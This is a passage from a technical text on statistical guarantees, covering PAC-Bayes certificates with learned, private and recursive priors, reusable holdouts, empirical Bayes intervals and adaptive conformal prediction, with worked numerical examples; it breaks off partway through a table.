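The held-out test gives a slightly better certificate than PAC-Bayes does with the unchanged prior. The test covers one classifier chosen in advance, so its bound has a $\ln(1/\delta)$ term where the PAC-Bayes bound has the larger $\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)$.

With plenty of data and the same error on the examples used for scoring, the simplest method gives the best certificate. A learned prior is therefore worth using only if it leads to a better classifier. It may do so because the posterior can learn from all 50,000 examples, including the ones used to score it.

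### Self-certified learning

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call a method self-certified if it uses all the available data to produce both a predictor and a reasonably tight certificate for it. They tested such methods on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They trained the prior on half the training images and the posterior on all 60,000, then scored the posterior on the half not used to train the prior.

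Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained a certificate of 1.55 per cent for their best small convolutional network, at a confidence level of 96.5 per cent. The network's error on the 10,000 test images was 1.04 per cent. When they centred the prior on random weights instead, the best certificate was 21.65 per cent and that network's test error was 5.13 per cent.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also used the certificate to choose settings such as the learning rate, which would normally require another set of held-out data. Strictly, a certificate chosen as the best of $C$ candidates needs a correction, which adds at most $\ln(C)/30{,}000$ to the right-hand side of the kl bound. For a thousand candidates this is 0.00023, and they consider the effect insignificant.

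"Self-certified" doesn't mean that the network vouches for itself. The certificate rests on 30,000 labels that the prior has never seen, and these do the same job as Roxanne's dipstick. The remaining assumptions are that future images come from the same source as the training images and that the prior really is independent of the scoring half. If the second assumption is false, nothing in the certificate will reveal it. A prior based on a network that someone had already trained on the scoring images would start closer to a good fit, so the certificate would look better than it should. (A certificate for a language model that judges other models would have the same weakness if its training data included the scoring cases.)

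### Is this only a train-test split?

García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) choose not to use learned priors in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*. They argue that on harder tasks the method amounts to an ordinary train-test split "with the added complexity of the PAC-Bayes framework". They cite experiments by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, in which the posterior hardly moved from the prior and performed no better. They use priors fixed before seeing the data, but concede that such certificates for neural networks are much weaker than estimates from a train-test split.

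The MNIST results support their objection too. For the network with the 1.55 per cent certificate, the divergence was only 0.0001 per scoring example and the prior's test error was already 1.04 per cent, so the second stage of training had changed almost nothing. Foong and colleagues point out that when posterior and prior coincide, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is the same as a standard test-set bound except for an extra term, $\ln(2\sqrt n)/n$, which makes it slightly worse.

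PAC-Bayes should be more useful when data are scarce, because setting some aside for a test then substantially harms training. Foong and colleagues tested this on artificial classification tasks of 30 or 60 points. To give each method its best chance, they trained neural networks on 80,000 such tasks to produce the priors, posteriors and classifiers that made each type of certificate as tight as possible on average. They then measured the certificates on 1,024 new tasks.

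Training on 40 per cent of the points and testing on the held-out 60 per cent with the exact binomial formula gave the tightest bounds. The best PAC-Bayes bounds were looser, but still slightly tighter than the Chernoff bound, a common test-set bound.

The choice of formula matters at this size. If a classifier makes one mistake on 18 test points and $\delta=0.1$, the exact binomial bound on its error is 20 per cent, the Chernoff bound is 24 per cent, and the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is 35 per cent even if the divergence is zero. Foong and colleagues prove that no bound in the general PAC-Bayes family they study can match the binomial bound when posterior and prior coincide.

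With the held-out test, however, the classifiers with the best certificates were trained on 40 per cent of the data and had roughly twice the true error of the PAC-Bayes classifiers. A user with 30 data points may therefore have to choose between a more accurate classifier and a tighter certificate. Someone who must show a regulator that the error is below a limit might prefer the tighter certificate, but the people affected by the mistakes would be better off with the more accurate classifier.

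Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) defend learned priors in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*. They stress that all the data still train the model, and only the data for scoring are restricted. They aim to explain why neural networks do well on new data, rather than to certify that they do. A held-out test can show that a network generalises, but not why. A PAC-Bayes bound gives a partial explanation, which is that part of the data was enough to predict roughly where training would end up.

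They also show that some bounds are useless without a learned prior. In an example with 100 training points, the algorithm takes large steps at first and smaller ones later, so noise in the early points has a lasting effect on the weights. Even the best prior chosen with full knowledge of the data source, but without seeing the sample, gives a vacuous bound because it can't account for that noise. A prior that uses the first 24 points gives a bound of about 15 per cent.

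Dziugaite and colleagues obtained a bound of 11 per cent for networks trained on MNIST by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method. The best published bound had been 46 per cent. They kept the posterior centred on the weights that training had found, because they wanted to explain those weights.

This answers the objection for people who study learning, but not for people who need a certificate and have enough data for a separate test. For the second group, García-Pérez and colleagues seem to be right.

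### Priors that depend on the source but not the sample

Splitting the data leaves fewer points for the certificate, which excludes those used to train the prior. Several methods try to avoid this by evaluating the posterior on all the data.

One approach uses the fact that the prior must be the same for every sample but can depend on the unknown source that generates the samples. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2018) describes how Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor did this. Their posterior gives each classifier a weight proportional to $e^{-\tau \hat r_S(h)}$, so a larger $\tau$ puts more weight on classifiers that fit the sample. Their prior has the same form, with the true error $r(h)$ in place of the sample error. This prior can't be calculated, but it doesn't need to be, because Lever and colleagues proved an upper bound on the divergence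 between the posterior and the prior that depends only on $\tau$, $n$ and $\delta$.

The weakness is that the same bound applies to every possible data source, including one with random labels. It must therefore become useless once $\tau$ is large enough for the classifier to memorise random labels, even if the real labels aren't random. The main term in the bound is $\tau^2/(2n^2)$. When $\tau=n$, this term alone allows an error of 39 per cent for a classifier that makes no mistakes on its sample.

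Another approach is to use a stable learning algorithm, one whose output barely changes when any one example is replaced. Its output on the actual sample will usually be close to its average output over all possible samples. A prior centred on that average depends only on the source, and the divergence from it will be small. Again, the bound doesn't require computing the prior, but it does require a proof that the algorithm is stable.

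### The reusable holdout

Analysts often test many ideas on the same held-out data and use each result to decide what to try next. After a while, the data are no longer independent of the ideas. The most general way to reuse data comes from work on this broader problem.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with pure noise. Its experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. An imaginary analyst kept only the attributes whose correlation with the label was at least one standard deviation from zero in both sets, and in the same direction. She then combined 500 of them into a classifier that was over 63 per cent accurate on the held-out data.

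About 5 per cent of the attributes, or 500, pass the filter by luck alone. Their average correlation with the label in the held-out data is about 0.015. A single attribute with such a weak correlation would be useless, but 500 added together appear to predict about 63 per cent of the held-out labels.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, answers the analyst's queries without giving her direct access to the held-out data. For each quantity she asks about, it compares the averages on the training and held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training average, so she learns only that they agree. If they differ, it returns the held-out average with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. In the same experiment, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting to the held-out data. Dwork and colleagues used a lower threshold and less noise than their proof requires,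 so this result supports the method in practice but doesn't test the guarantee.

With $n$ held-out points, Thresholdout can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with $n$, as long as the analyst's ideas fail the check at most about $n^2$ times. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this limit on bad hypotheses as a drawback and proposes a mechanism that gives only yes-or-no answers.

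Giving less information helps because it limits the number of possible answers. In the simplest case, a holdout is used to answer 20 yes-or-no questions, so only $2^{20}$ sets of answers are possible, or about a million. If the final analysis would mislead with probability at most one in a billion after any set of answers fixed in advance, then it misleads with probability at most about one in a thousand when the answers come from the data.

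### Private priors

Thresholdout's proof uses differential privacy, a property that computer scientists devised to protect people's records. A randomised algorithm $A$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example, and any set $B$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr(A(S)\in B)\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(A(S')\in B).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, replacing one example changes the probability of any result by at most about 1 per cent. With $\varepsilon=1$, the probability can change by up to a factor of about 2.7. Privacy still holds under repeated use, since ten steps that are each $\varepsilon$-private are together $10\varepsilon$-private. Dwork and colleagues note that ordinary stability lacks this property.

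*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), by the same group, first linked privacy to valid inference. The 2015 paper expressed this link using a quantity called max-information. Suppose the max-information between a dataset and an algorithm's output is $k$. If an event would have probability $p$ were the two independent, then its actual probability is at most $e^k p$ plus a small additive term. Dwork and colleagues proved that private algorithms have low max-information.

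Dziugaite and Roy applied this to priors. The event to avoid is a false certificate. If a private algorithm chooses the prior, the chance of that event is at most $e^k$ times what it would be with an independent prior. To compensate, they run the original theorem with a much smaller $\delta$. This adds a penalty to the right-hand side of the bound:

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

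The $\delta$ inside the main logarithm is also halved. In return, all $n$ examples can both choose the prior and score the posterior.

For $n=50{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the penalty is 0.00012 at $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 0.507 at $\varepsilon=1$. A posterior with a 2 per cent error on the sample and a divergence of 50 from its prior has a certificate of 2.8 per cent at $\varepsilon=0.01$, where the penalty makes almost no difference. At $\varepsilon=1$, its certificate is about 45 per cent.

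However, a prior with $\varepsilon=0.01$ can't depend much on the data. One private method is to draw the prior's centre from the distribution with weights $e^{-\tau\hat r_S(h)}$. For errors between 0 and 1, this method is $2\tau/n$-private, so $\varepsilon=0.01$ limits $\tau$ to 250 when $n=50{,}000$. The divergence between the posterior and the prior is larger when the prior fits the data less well. Dziugaite and Roy report that the best $\varepsilon$ is often much less than one and can be hard to achieve.

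They tried the method on MNIST, with $\tau=1{,}000$ for the prior and larger values for the posterior:

| $\tau$ for the posterior | Test error | Bound with private prior | Bound of Lever and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 12% | 21% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 7% | 35% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 6% | 65% | 100% |

The private prior did better each time, but the certificates got worse as the classifiers improved.

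Privacy is an attractive assumption to be left with because it is a property of the algorithm, so a mathematician can prove it without knowing anything about the data source. But drawing exactly from the required distribution is impractical for a neural network, so Dziugaite and Roy used an approximate method. They proved that a prior need only be close to a private one, with a further penalty for the distance, but they couldn't measure how close theirs was. They looked for violated bounds as a warning sign and found none, though they acknowledge that the bounds may have been loose enough to hide the problem. A bound of 35 per cent on a true error of 7 per cent could be badly wrong and still not be violated.

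### Keeping the confidence from earlier rounds

Bayesian learners can process data in rounds and use each round's posterior as the next round's prior. With sample splitting, PAC-Bayes gained little from this, because only the last batch counted towards the certificate. The formula did not account for whether the prior had been trained on 100 examples or a million.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a simple solution in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*. Split the sample into $S_1$ and $S_2$, train a prior $\pi$ on $S_1$, and let $\rho$ be the final posterior. For any number $\gamma$,

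$$r(\rho)=\big[r(\rho)-\gamma\, r(\pi)\big]+\gamma\, r(\pi).$$

The bracket compares the posterior with a scaled-down version of the prior, and it is evaluated on $S_2$ alone, since $\pi$ doesn't depend on those data. The last term is the error of $\pi$, which can be evaluated on both $S_1$ and $S_2$. Relative to an earlier prior $\pi_0$ fixed in advance, $\pi$ is itself a posterior, and a posterior may depend on the data used to evaluate it.

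One can then apply the same step to $\pi$, and so on back to $\pi_0$. Each batch is used to train a distribution and to help score it. $\gamma$ must not depend on the batches used to score the comparison. The total chance of error $\delta$ is split equally among the rounds. With $\gamma=1/2$, each round's bound is half the previous one plus the bound on the comparison. In the last of eight rounds on MNIST, for instance, the previous bound was 16.6 per cent and the bound on the comparison was 7.4 per cent, which gives a new bound of about 15.8 per cent.

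The table compares this method with others on the same data. The "reference classifier" method also splits the error into two parts, but it evaluates both using only the second half of the data.

| Method | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Prior fixed in advance | 33.5% | 45.7% |
| Prior learned on half the data | 37.1% | 40.8% |
| Learned prior and reference classifier | 15.1% | 19.2% |
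| Recursive, 2 rounds | 13.9% | 32.1% |
| Recursive, 8 rounds | 9.7% | 15.8% |

With two rounds, the recursive certificate is worse than the one from the reference classifier, but with eight, the recursive classifier and its certificate are both the best in the table. Every method here still did far worse than the networks of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, whose fully connected network had a test error of 2.0 per cent on MNIST and a certificate of 2.8 per cent with an ordinary learned prior. The results therefore show the benefit of recursion under only one training procedure.

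The method has quickly become textbook material, with its own section in Seldin (2026), *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. (Seldin is one of its inventors.)

The theorem of Wu and colleagues requires all the batches to be parts of one i.i.d. sample. The sample can be split in any way that doesn't affect which examples come in. A safe explorer breaks this condition because its first-round results decide where it is allowed to explore in the second. The theorem therefore doesn't cover safe exploration, even though recursion looks well suited to a system that keeps learning while it operates.

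## Empirical Bayes intervals

Empirical Bayes is a statistical method for estimating many similar quantities at once, such as the quality of every school in a region. It treats the quantities as draws from one distribution, estimates that distribution from all the data, and uses it as the prior for each quantity. A bad prior can make the result false, whereas in PAC-Bayes it only makes the certificate loose. Empirical Bayes intervals are often much shorter than ordinary ones, but their coverage is an average over all the quantities.

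### Learning about one unit from the others

Herbert Robbins introduced empirical Bayes in the 1950s. According to *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes* (Efron, 2019), his key idea was that the whole dataset can help estimate each parameter.

One of Robbins's formulas shows how. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 drivers, of whom 700 made no claims last year and 210 made one. Each driver has a long-run claim rate, and yearly claims follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The 700 drivers' own records suggest a rate of zero, which is surely too low. Robbins showed that the average rate among drivers with $x$ claims is

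$$(x+1)\times\frac{\text{share of drivers with } x+1 \text{ claims}}{\text{share of drivers with } x \text{ claims}}.$$

For $x=0$ this gives $210/700$, or 0.3 claims a year. The insurer estimated this rate for the drivers without claims by counting the drivers who had one claim.

In the 1970s, Bradley Efron and Carl Morris made the approach practical for small numbers of units. In their best-known example, they predicted the season batting averages of 18 baseball players from each player's first 45 times at bat. *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference* (Morris, 1983) reports that the method moved each player's early average about two thirds of the way towards the group average of .266, so a player who started at .400 got a prediction of about .310. The method's 95 per cent intervals were 37 per cent shorter than the ordinary ones and contained all 18 true averages, compared with 17 for the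 ordinary intervals.

### Why pulling towards the centre reduces error

Suppose unit $i$ has a true effect $\theta_i$, and its reading $Y_i$ equals $\theta_i$ plus normal noise with variance $V$. The effects themselves come from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $A$. Consider the estimate

$$\hat\theta_i=(1-B)\,Y_i+B\mu,$$

where $B$, between 0 and 1, sets how far to pull the reading towards the centre. Statisticians call this pull shrinkage. The estimate's error is $(1-B)$ times the noise, minus $B(\theta_i-\mu)$, so its average squared error over all units is

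$$(1-B)^2V+B^2A.$$

The average squared error is smallest when $B=V/(V+A)$, where it equals $V(1-B)$. If $V=A=1$, then $B=1/2$ and the error is 0.5, half that of the raw readings. Shrinkage helps because noise makes the readings more spread out than the effects, so an unusually high reading is probably high partly by luck.

The analyst doesn't know $\mu$ or $A$ but can estimate both from the readings. The average of the readings estimates $\mu$. Their variance estimates $V+A$, so subtracting $V$ gives an estimate of $A$. Charles Stein proved that, with at least four units and an estimated centre, a closely related estimator has lower expected total squared error than the raw readings. This holds whatever the true effects are, even if they aren't random.

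The total expected error falls, but the expected error for individual units can rise. With $V=A=1$, the expected squared error falls from 1 to 0.25 for a unit at the centre, but rises to 4.25 for a unit 4 away from it. Stein's result also assumes that errors on all units matter equally. Morris points out that it fails if errors on one unit matter even twice as much as the average for the others.

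### Which units the 95 per cent covers

When $\mu$ and $A$ are known, the 95 per cent interval is $\hat\theta_i\pm1.96\sqrt{V(1-B)}$. With $V=A=1$ and $\mu=0$, this is $Y_i/2\pm1.39$, compared with $Y_i\pm1.96$ for the ordinary interval. The 95 per cent is a probability over both the noise and the draw of the effect. If we instead fix the effect at $\theta$ and repeat only the noise, the coverage is

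$$\Phi(\theta+2.77)-\Phi(\theta-2.77),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

| True effect | Coverage of the empirical Bayes interval | Coverage of the ordinary interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 95% |
| 1 | 96.2% | 95% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 95% |
| 3 | 41.0% | 95% |
| 4 | 11.0% | 95% |

Suppose the units are machines, the effect measures some hazard, and any value above 3.5 is dangerous. A machine whose true value is 4 will typically have a reading near 4. If the reading is exactly 4, the interval runs from 0.61 to 3.39, so an inspector who relies on it will pass the machine. This inspector would pass a machine with a true value of 4 about 59 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for an inspector using the ordinary interval.

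The shorter interval has a reasonable defence. The inspector sees only the readings, not the true effects. If the effects really are normal with variance 1, only about one machine in 32,000 has a true effect above 4, and 95 per cent of the machines that read 4 have true effects between 0.61 and 3.39. The interval is then correct even for machines the inspector singles out because of an alarming reading.

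This defence depends on the far tail of the prior, where there are few readings to check it. If one machine in a hundred had a true effect of 4, its poor coverage would lower average coverage by less than one percentage point. Its reading might not stand out either, because even when all the effects come from the assumed normal distribution, about 37 per cent of batches of 100 machines will include a reading at least 4 away from the centre.

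### Treating an estimated prior as known

So far the prior's variance $A$ was known. The simplest way to use an estimate of $A$ is to put it into the formula as if it were the true value. Statisticians call the result a plug-in interval. With few units, this method can go badly wrong.

With ten units, $V=1$ and $A=0.5$, the readings have a variance of 1.5, but their sample variance falls below 1 about 26 per cent of the time. Subtracting the noise variance then gives a negative estimate of $A$, which the analyst sets to zero because a variance can't be negative. That makes $B=1$, so all ten estimates equal the group average and all ten intervals have zero width. The analyst reports that the units are identical and that their common value is known exactly. Because this happens in about a quarter of datasets, the plug-in interval can cover the true effects at most about three quarters of the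 time.

The lack of a good interval held the method back. Morris (1977), in *Interval estimation for empirical bayes generalizations of Stein's estimator*, gave it as one reason why few people used Stein's estimator. His 1983 paper makes two changes when there are $k$ units with equal noise and the readings supply the centre. It reduces the estimated shrinkage to

$$\hat B=\frac{k-3}{k-1}\cdot\frac{V}{V+\hat A},$$

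where $\hat A$ is the estimated variance of the effects, or zero if the estimate is negative. It also replaces the plug-in variance $V(1-\hat B)$ with

$$s_i^2=V\Big(1-\frac{k-1}{k}\hat B\Big)+\frac{2}{k-3}\,\hat B^2\,(Y_i-\bar Y)^2,$$

where $\bar Y$ is the average reading. The first term allows for error in the estimated centre. The second allows for error in the estimated shrinkage, which matters most for units far from the centre because shrinkage moves them furthest.

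In the example with ten units and $\hat A=0$, the corrected shrinkage is 0.78 instead of 1. A unit whose reading equals the group average gets an interval of $\pm1.07$, and one whose reading is 2 away gets $\pm1.95$, almost as wide as the ordinary interval. Morris had no formal proof that these intervals always reach their stated coverage, but his calculations suggested that any shortfall would be negligible. All of this assumes normal effects.

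### When the effects are not normal

Assuming normal noise is often safe, because a reading is usually an average of many observations. Assuming normal effects is harder to justify. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2021) shows that if the effects are not normal, a 95 per cent normal-prior interval can cover as few as 74 per cent of units on average, and a 90 per cent interval as few as 63 per cent, even when the analyst has the right mean and variance.

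The worst case arises when the noise is much larger than the spread of the effects. Shrinkage then moves every estimate almost to the centre, and each interval becomes roughly the centre plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the effects. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most $1/1.96^2$, or 26 per cent, of any distribution can lie outside that interval. A distribution comes close to this limit if about 74 per cent of units are exactly at the centre and the rest are just beyond the ends of the interval.

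Armstrong and colleagues' rule of thumb is that average coverage falls short by less than 5 percentage points if the estimate keeps at least 30 per cent of each reading's distance from the centre. In the example with $V=A=1$, where the estimate keeps half, average coverage can't fall below about 93 per cent.

They also construct a robust interval, which keeps the same estimate but has a different width. Let $w=1-B$ be the share of the distance that the estimate keeps. Shrinkage gives each unit's estimate a bias, whose size in units of the estimate's own noise is

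$$b_i=\frac{(1-w)\,|\theta_i-\mu|}{w\sqrt V}.$$

Nobody can observe $b_i$ for any one unit, but the average of $b_i^2$ across units is $V/A$, which can be estimated from the data. The method finds the distribution of biases with this average square that would make the intervals miss most often. It then widens the intervals until they would miss only 5 per cent of the time even under that distribution. In practice, the method also uses the estimated fourth moment of the effects, which describes how heavy their tails are, to keep the intervals from being wider than necessary.

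With $V=A=1$ and only the variance known, the robust interval's half-width is about 1.63, between 1.39 for the normal prior and 1.96 for the ordinary interval. The 95 per cent average coverage now holds whatever shape the distribution of effects has, and also if the effects are fixed numbers. However, the interval still covers a unit whose true effect is 4 only about 23 per cent of the time.

The guarantee is exact only in the limit of many units. In simulations with 100 to 500 units and normal noise, average coverage fell as low as 79 per cent for the normal-prior intervals but never below 91.8 per cent for the robust intervals. With strongly skewed noise and only ten observations per unit, coverage of the robust intervals fell to about 88 per cent.

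Armstrong and colleagues applied the method to estimates by Raj Chetty and Nathaniel Hendren of how American neighbourhoods affect children's later incomes. The estimates cover 595 commuting zones, and each effect is the change in a child's income rank at age 26 from spending one more year of childhood in that zone. The estimates come from families who moved. They are very noisy for small zones, so the method shrinks them towards a prediction based on how permanent residents' children fared.

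For children whose parents were at the 25th percentile of income, the ordinary 90 per cent intervals had an average half-width equivalent to \$643 of yearly income. The robust intervals reduced this to \$160, and normal-prior intervals would have reduced it to about \$100. But the estimates kept on average only 9 per cent of each reading's distance from the prediction, far below the 30 per cent in the rule of thumb, and the effects appeared to have very heavy tails. Normal-prior intervals could therefore have missed nearly 23 per cent of the effects on average instead of 10 per cent, so the robust intervals seem well worth the extra \$60 of half-width.

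The robust intervals for New York City and Buffalo were similar to the ordinary ones, while those for small zones such as Plattsburgh and Watertown were much shorter. These intervals suit a researcher studying the whole country. A family choosing one small town has less assurance, because the intervals are least reliable for the towns that differ most from their predictions, and the family can't tell from the data which towns those are.

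### Guarantees for each group

Hoff (2022), in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*, warns that average coverage offers little protection to outlying groups. His examples include students who struggle with tests and counties with high levels of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, and these are probably the groups that matter most.

Hoff describes a way to use the other groups' data while keeping coverage for every group. An ordinary 95 per cent interval contains every candidate value that a test with a 5 per cent error rate doesn't reject. Each test usually splits its 5 per cent equally between readings that are too high and readings that are too low. An unequal split is just as valid, because the test for the true value still rejects it only 5 per cent of the time. A prior estimated from the other groups can therefore determine which split should give the shortest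 interval. If the prior is wrong, the interval gets longer but keeps its coverage.

In a survey of radon in 916 Minnesota households across 82 counties, the empirical Bayes intervals were shorter than the ordinary ones in 77 counties, and the ordinary intervals were 30 per cent wider on average. Both kinds have exact coverage for every county if the measurements within each county are normally distributed.

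The reduction in length is much smaller than in the neighbourhood study. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 1961 result that, when the noise level is known, 95 per cent intervals with guaranteed coverage for every unit can't be more than 15 per cent shorter on average than the ordinary ones. (The radon intervals also had to allow for unknown noise levels, so this limit doesn't apply to them directly.) Most of the reduction from shrinkage therefore comes from allowing some units to have poor coverage. An inspector looking for dangerous machines is clearly better off with the smaller reduction and guaranteed coverage for every machine.

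### Estimating a curve's smoothness

Empirical Bayes can also estimate a single curve. An analyst writes the curve as a sum of waves of increasing frequency, with coefficients $\theta_1,\theta_2,\ldots$ that take the place of the schools or players. The prior for $\theta_i$ is normal with mean zero and variance $i^{-1-2\alpha}$. A larger $\alpha$ makes the high-frequency coefficients smaller and the curve smoother. The analyst chooses the $\alpha$ that makes the data most probable, then reports a credible set, which contains, say, 95 per cent of the posterior probability.

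In *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015) studied how often an adaptive credible set contains the true curve. Coverage had to be poor for some curves, because Low's theorem shows that honest bands can't adapt to unknown smoothness. They constructed explicit examples of such curves, which they call "inconvenient truths".

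Suppose noise hides every coefficient after the hundredth, and the true coefficients from the eleventh to the hundredth are zero. The data show ten substantial coefficients followed by ninety that look like zero, so the method estimates that the curve is very smooth and produces a small credible set. That set doesn't contain the curve, which has further substantial coefficients beyond the hundredth. In the theorem, one fixed curve has ever longer runs of zero coefficients. Each time the sample grows just large enough to reach the end of another run, the method again overestimates the curve's smoothness. Along this sequence of sample sizes, coverage falls towards zero, even if the analyst enlarges every set by a fixed factor.

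Coverage returns if the curve satisfies a "polished tail" condition. For constants $L_0$, $N_0$ and $\rho$, and every $N\ge N_0$, it requires

$$\sum_{i\ge N}\theta_i^2\ \le\ L_0\sum_{i=N}^{\rho N}\theta_i^2.$$

With $\rho=2$ and $L_0=10$, for example, the coefficients from 100 to 200 must account for at least a tenth of the total from 100 onwards, which rules out long gaps. The condition is weaker than self-similarity, but it also ties the invisible part of the curve to the visible part. Szabó and colleagues prove that credible sets enlarged by a suitable constant cover every such curve with probability approaching one. The constant depends on $L_0$, which the analyst has to supply.

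Like Bull with self-similarity, they argue that the exceptions are rare, partly because random draws from their priors satisfy the condition. Their argument has the same weakness as Bull's. *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"* (2015) adds that the same curve can satisfy the condition when written as a sum of waves from one family and violate it when written with another.

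### Are the data used twice?

The statistician Dennis Lindley remarked that "there is no one less Bayesian than an empirical Bayesian". A Bayesian prior is supposed to be fixed before the data arrive, but empirical Bayes estimates the prior from the readings and then combines it with those same readings, so it seems to count each reading twice.

With only one unit, the objection would defeat the method. The prior that best fits one reading is centred exactly on that reading and has no spread, so combining the two gives the same reading with a zero-width interval, as in the example of Roxanne's notebook.

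With many units, each reading has little influence on the prior, and an analyst can remove even that by estimating each unit's prior from the others, as Hoff's method does. The analyst can also put a prior on $\mu$ and $A$ and do one full Bayesian calculation, which counts each reading once. Efron notes that Morris's interval approximates the result. Statisticians can thus correct the error from using the data twice, and the error shrinks as units are added. In one of Efron's examples, a similar correction widened the estimated prior by 27 per cent with 50 units but by only 4 per cent with 400.

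The other units' readings are evidence about this unit only if the units are comparable, meaning that this unit doesn't differ from the rest in a way that bears on its effect. Having more units doesn't make this remaining assumption true. Morris warned that adding the success rate of a new product to the 18 batting averages would probably make the estimates worse.

Comparability matters less to someone who cares only about total error. Efron simulated 1,500 effects in two separate clusters, and empirical Bayes reduced the average squared error from 1 to 0.571. Knowing the true distribution of the effects would have reduced it only slightly further, to 0.563. If one cluster were traffic accidents and the other flood claims, an insurer planning next year's rates would still benefit, but someone assessing a single driver would not want flood claims in the calculation.

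The result can depend heavily on which units are treated as comparable. Efron analysed brain scans comparing six dyslexic children with six others at 15,443 locations, one of which had an adjusted reading of 2.3. The probability that the true effect there exceeded 2.3 was 3.6 per cent when he estimated the prior from all the locations, but 19.7 per cent when he used only the 186 at the same distance from the back of the brain. The smaller group is more relevant but gives a less stable estimate, with a standard error more than three times as large. Efron concludes that the choice is partly a scientific question that statistics can't settle.

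The readings can sometimes give reason to doubt that the units are comparable. Efron considers a unit with a reading of 5, higher than 47 of 50 others, and assumes a 5 per cent chance that any given unit comes from a different, much broader distribution. For this unit, the chance rises to 8.8 per cent, which is not a clear warning, and the analyst had to supply the initial 5 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that an analyst who worries about unequal coverage for men and women should include gender among the characteristics that predict the effect. Their method then aims for the stated average coverage within each group. It can't do this for unrecorded characteristics. For example, an aircraft engine with an unrecorded manufacturing fault gets the same prior as the sound engines in its fleet, and that prior pulls the estimate of its condition towards normal despite its alarming readings.

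## Adaptive conformal prediction

Empirical Bayes intervals average their coverage over many units, and somebody has to argue that the units are comparable. Adaptive conformal prediction averages over time instead. The system counts its own errors and adjusts its predictions to keep the error rate near a target. Its long-run guarantee holds for every possible sequence of data, so it requires no assumption about where the data come from. But the guarantee covers only the total number of errors, not when they happen or how much harm they do.

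### Why the order of the data matters

Suppose an electricity company forecasts demand for each hour and wants a range that contains actual demand 90 per cent of the time. In split conformal prediction, the company first fits a forecasting model, then applies it to 99 hours it kept out of the fitting. For each hour it calculates a score, such as the distance between forecast and actual demand. If the 90th smallest score is 40 megawatts, the company gives every new forecast a range of plus or minus 40 megawatts.

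The method works if the 99 old hours and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their scores is equally likely. Ignoring ties, the new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest. A bad model makes the range wider but does not change this probability.

Hourly electricity demand is not exchangeable, unlike independent draws from one source. In a heatwave, forecasts may be far too low for days, so each new score will probably be near the top of the ranking and the range will miss actual demand much more than 10 per cent of the time.

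### Letting errors set the error level

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error level of 10 per cent with a working level $\alpha_t$ that changes after every outcome. At step $t$, the company uses a score large enough to cover a share $1-\alpha_t$ of the past scores. It then updates the level:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

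Here $\alpha$ is the target, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the range missed and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.005$, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. The range becomes unlimited if the level falls below 0 and empty if it rises above 1.

The proof consists of adding up the updates. Over $T$ steps, the intermediate levels cancel, which leaves

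$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

The left side is the gap between the actual error rate and the target. The right side is small after many steps, because the working level can't move far. Below 0 the range is unlimited and can't miss, so the next update raises the level. Above 1 the range is empty and must miss, so the next update lowers it. The level therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, and

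$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

This argument uses no probability, so the guarantee holds on the sequence that actually happens. It also doesn't depend on how good the forecasts are, so it would work equally well for a model that guessed at random.

Gibbs and Candès used $\gamma=0.005$ in their experiments. Starting from $\alpha_1=0.1$, the bound after 1,000 steps is $0.905/5$, which guarantees only that the error rate is within about 18 percentage points of the 10 per cent target. With $\gamma=0.05$, the bound is about 2 points.

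This bound applies equally to too many errors and too few, but the equation above gives a tighter limit on too many. The working level starts at 0.1 and can't fall below $-0.0045$ when $\gamma=0.005$, so the number of errors can exceed the target by at most $0.1045/0.005$, or about 21. Over 1,000 steps, this limits the error rate to about 12 per cent.

| | $\gamma=0.005$ | $\gamma=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
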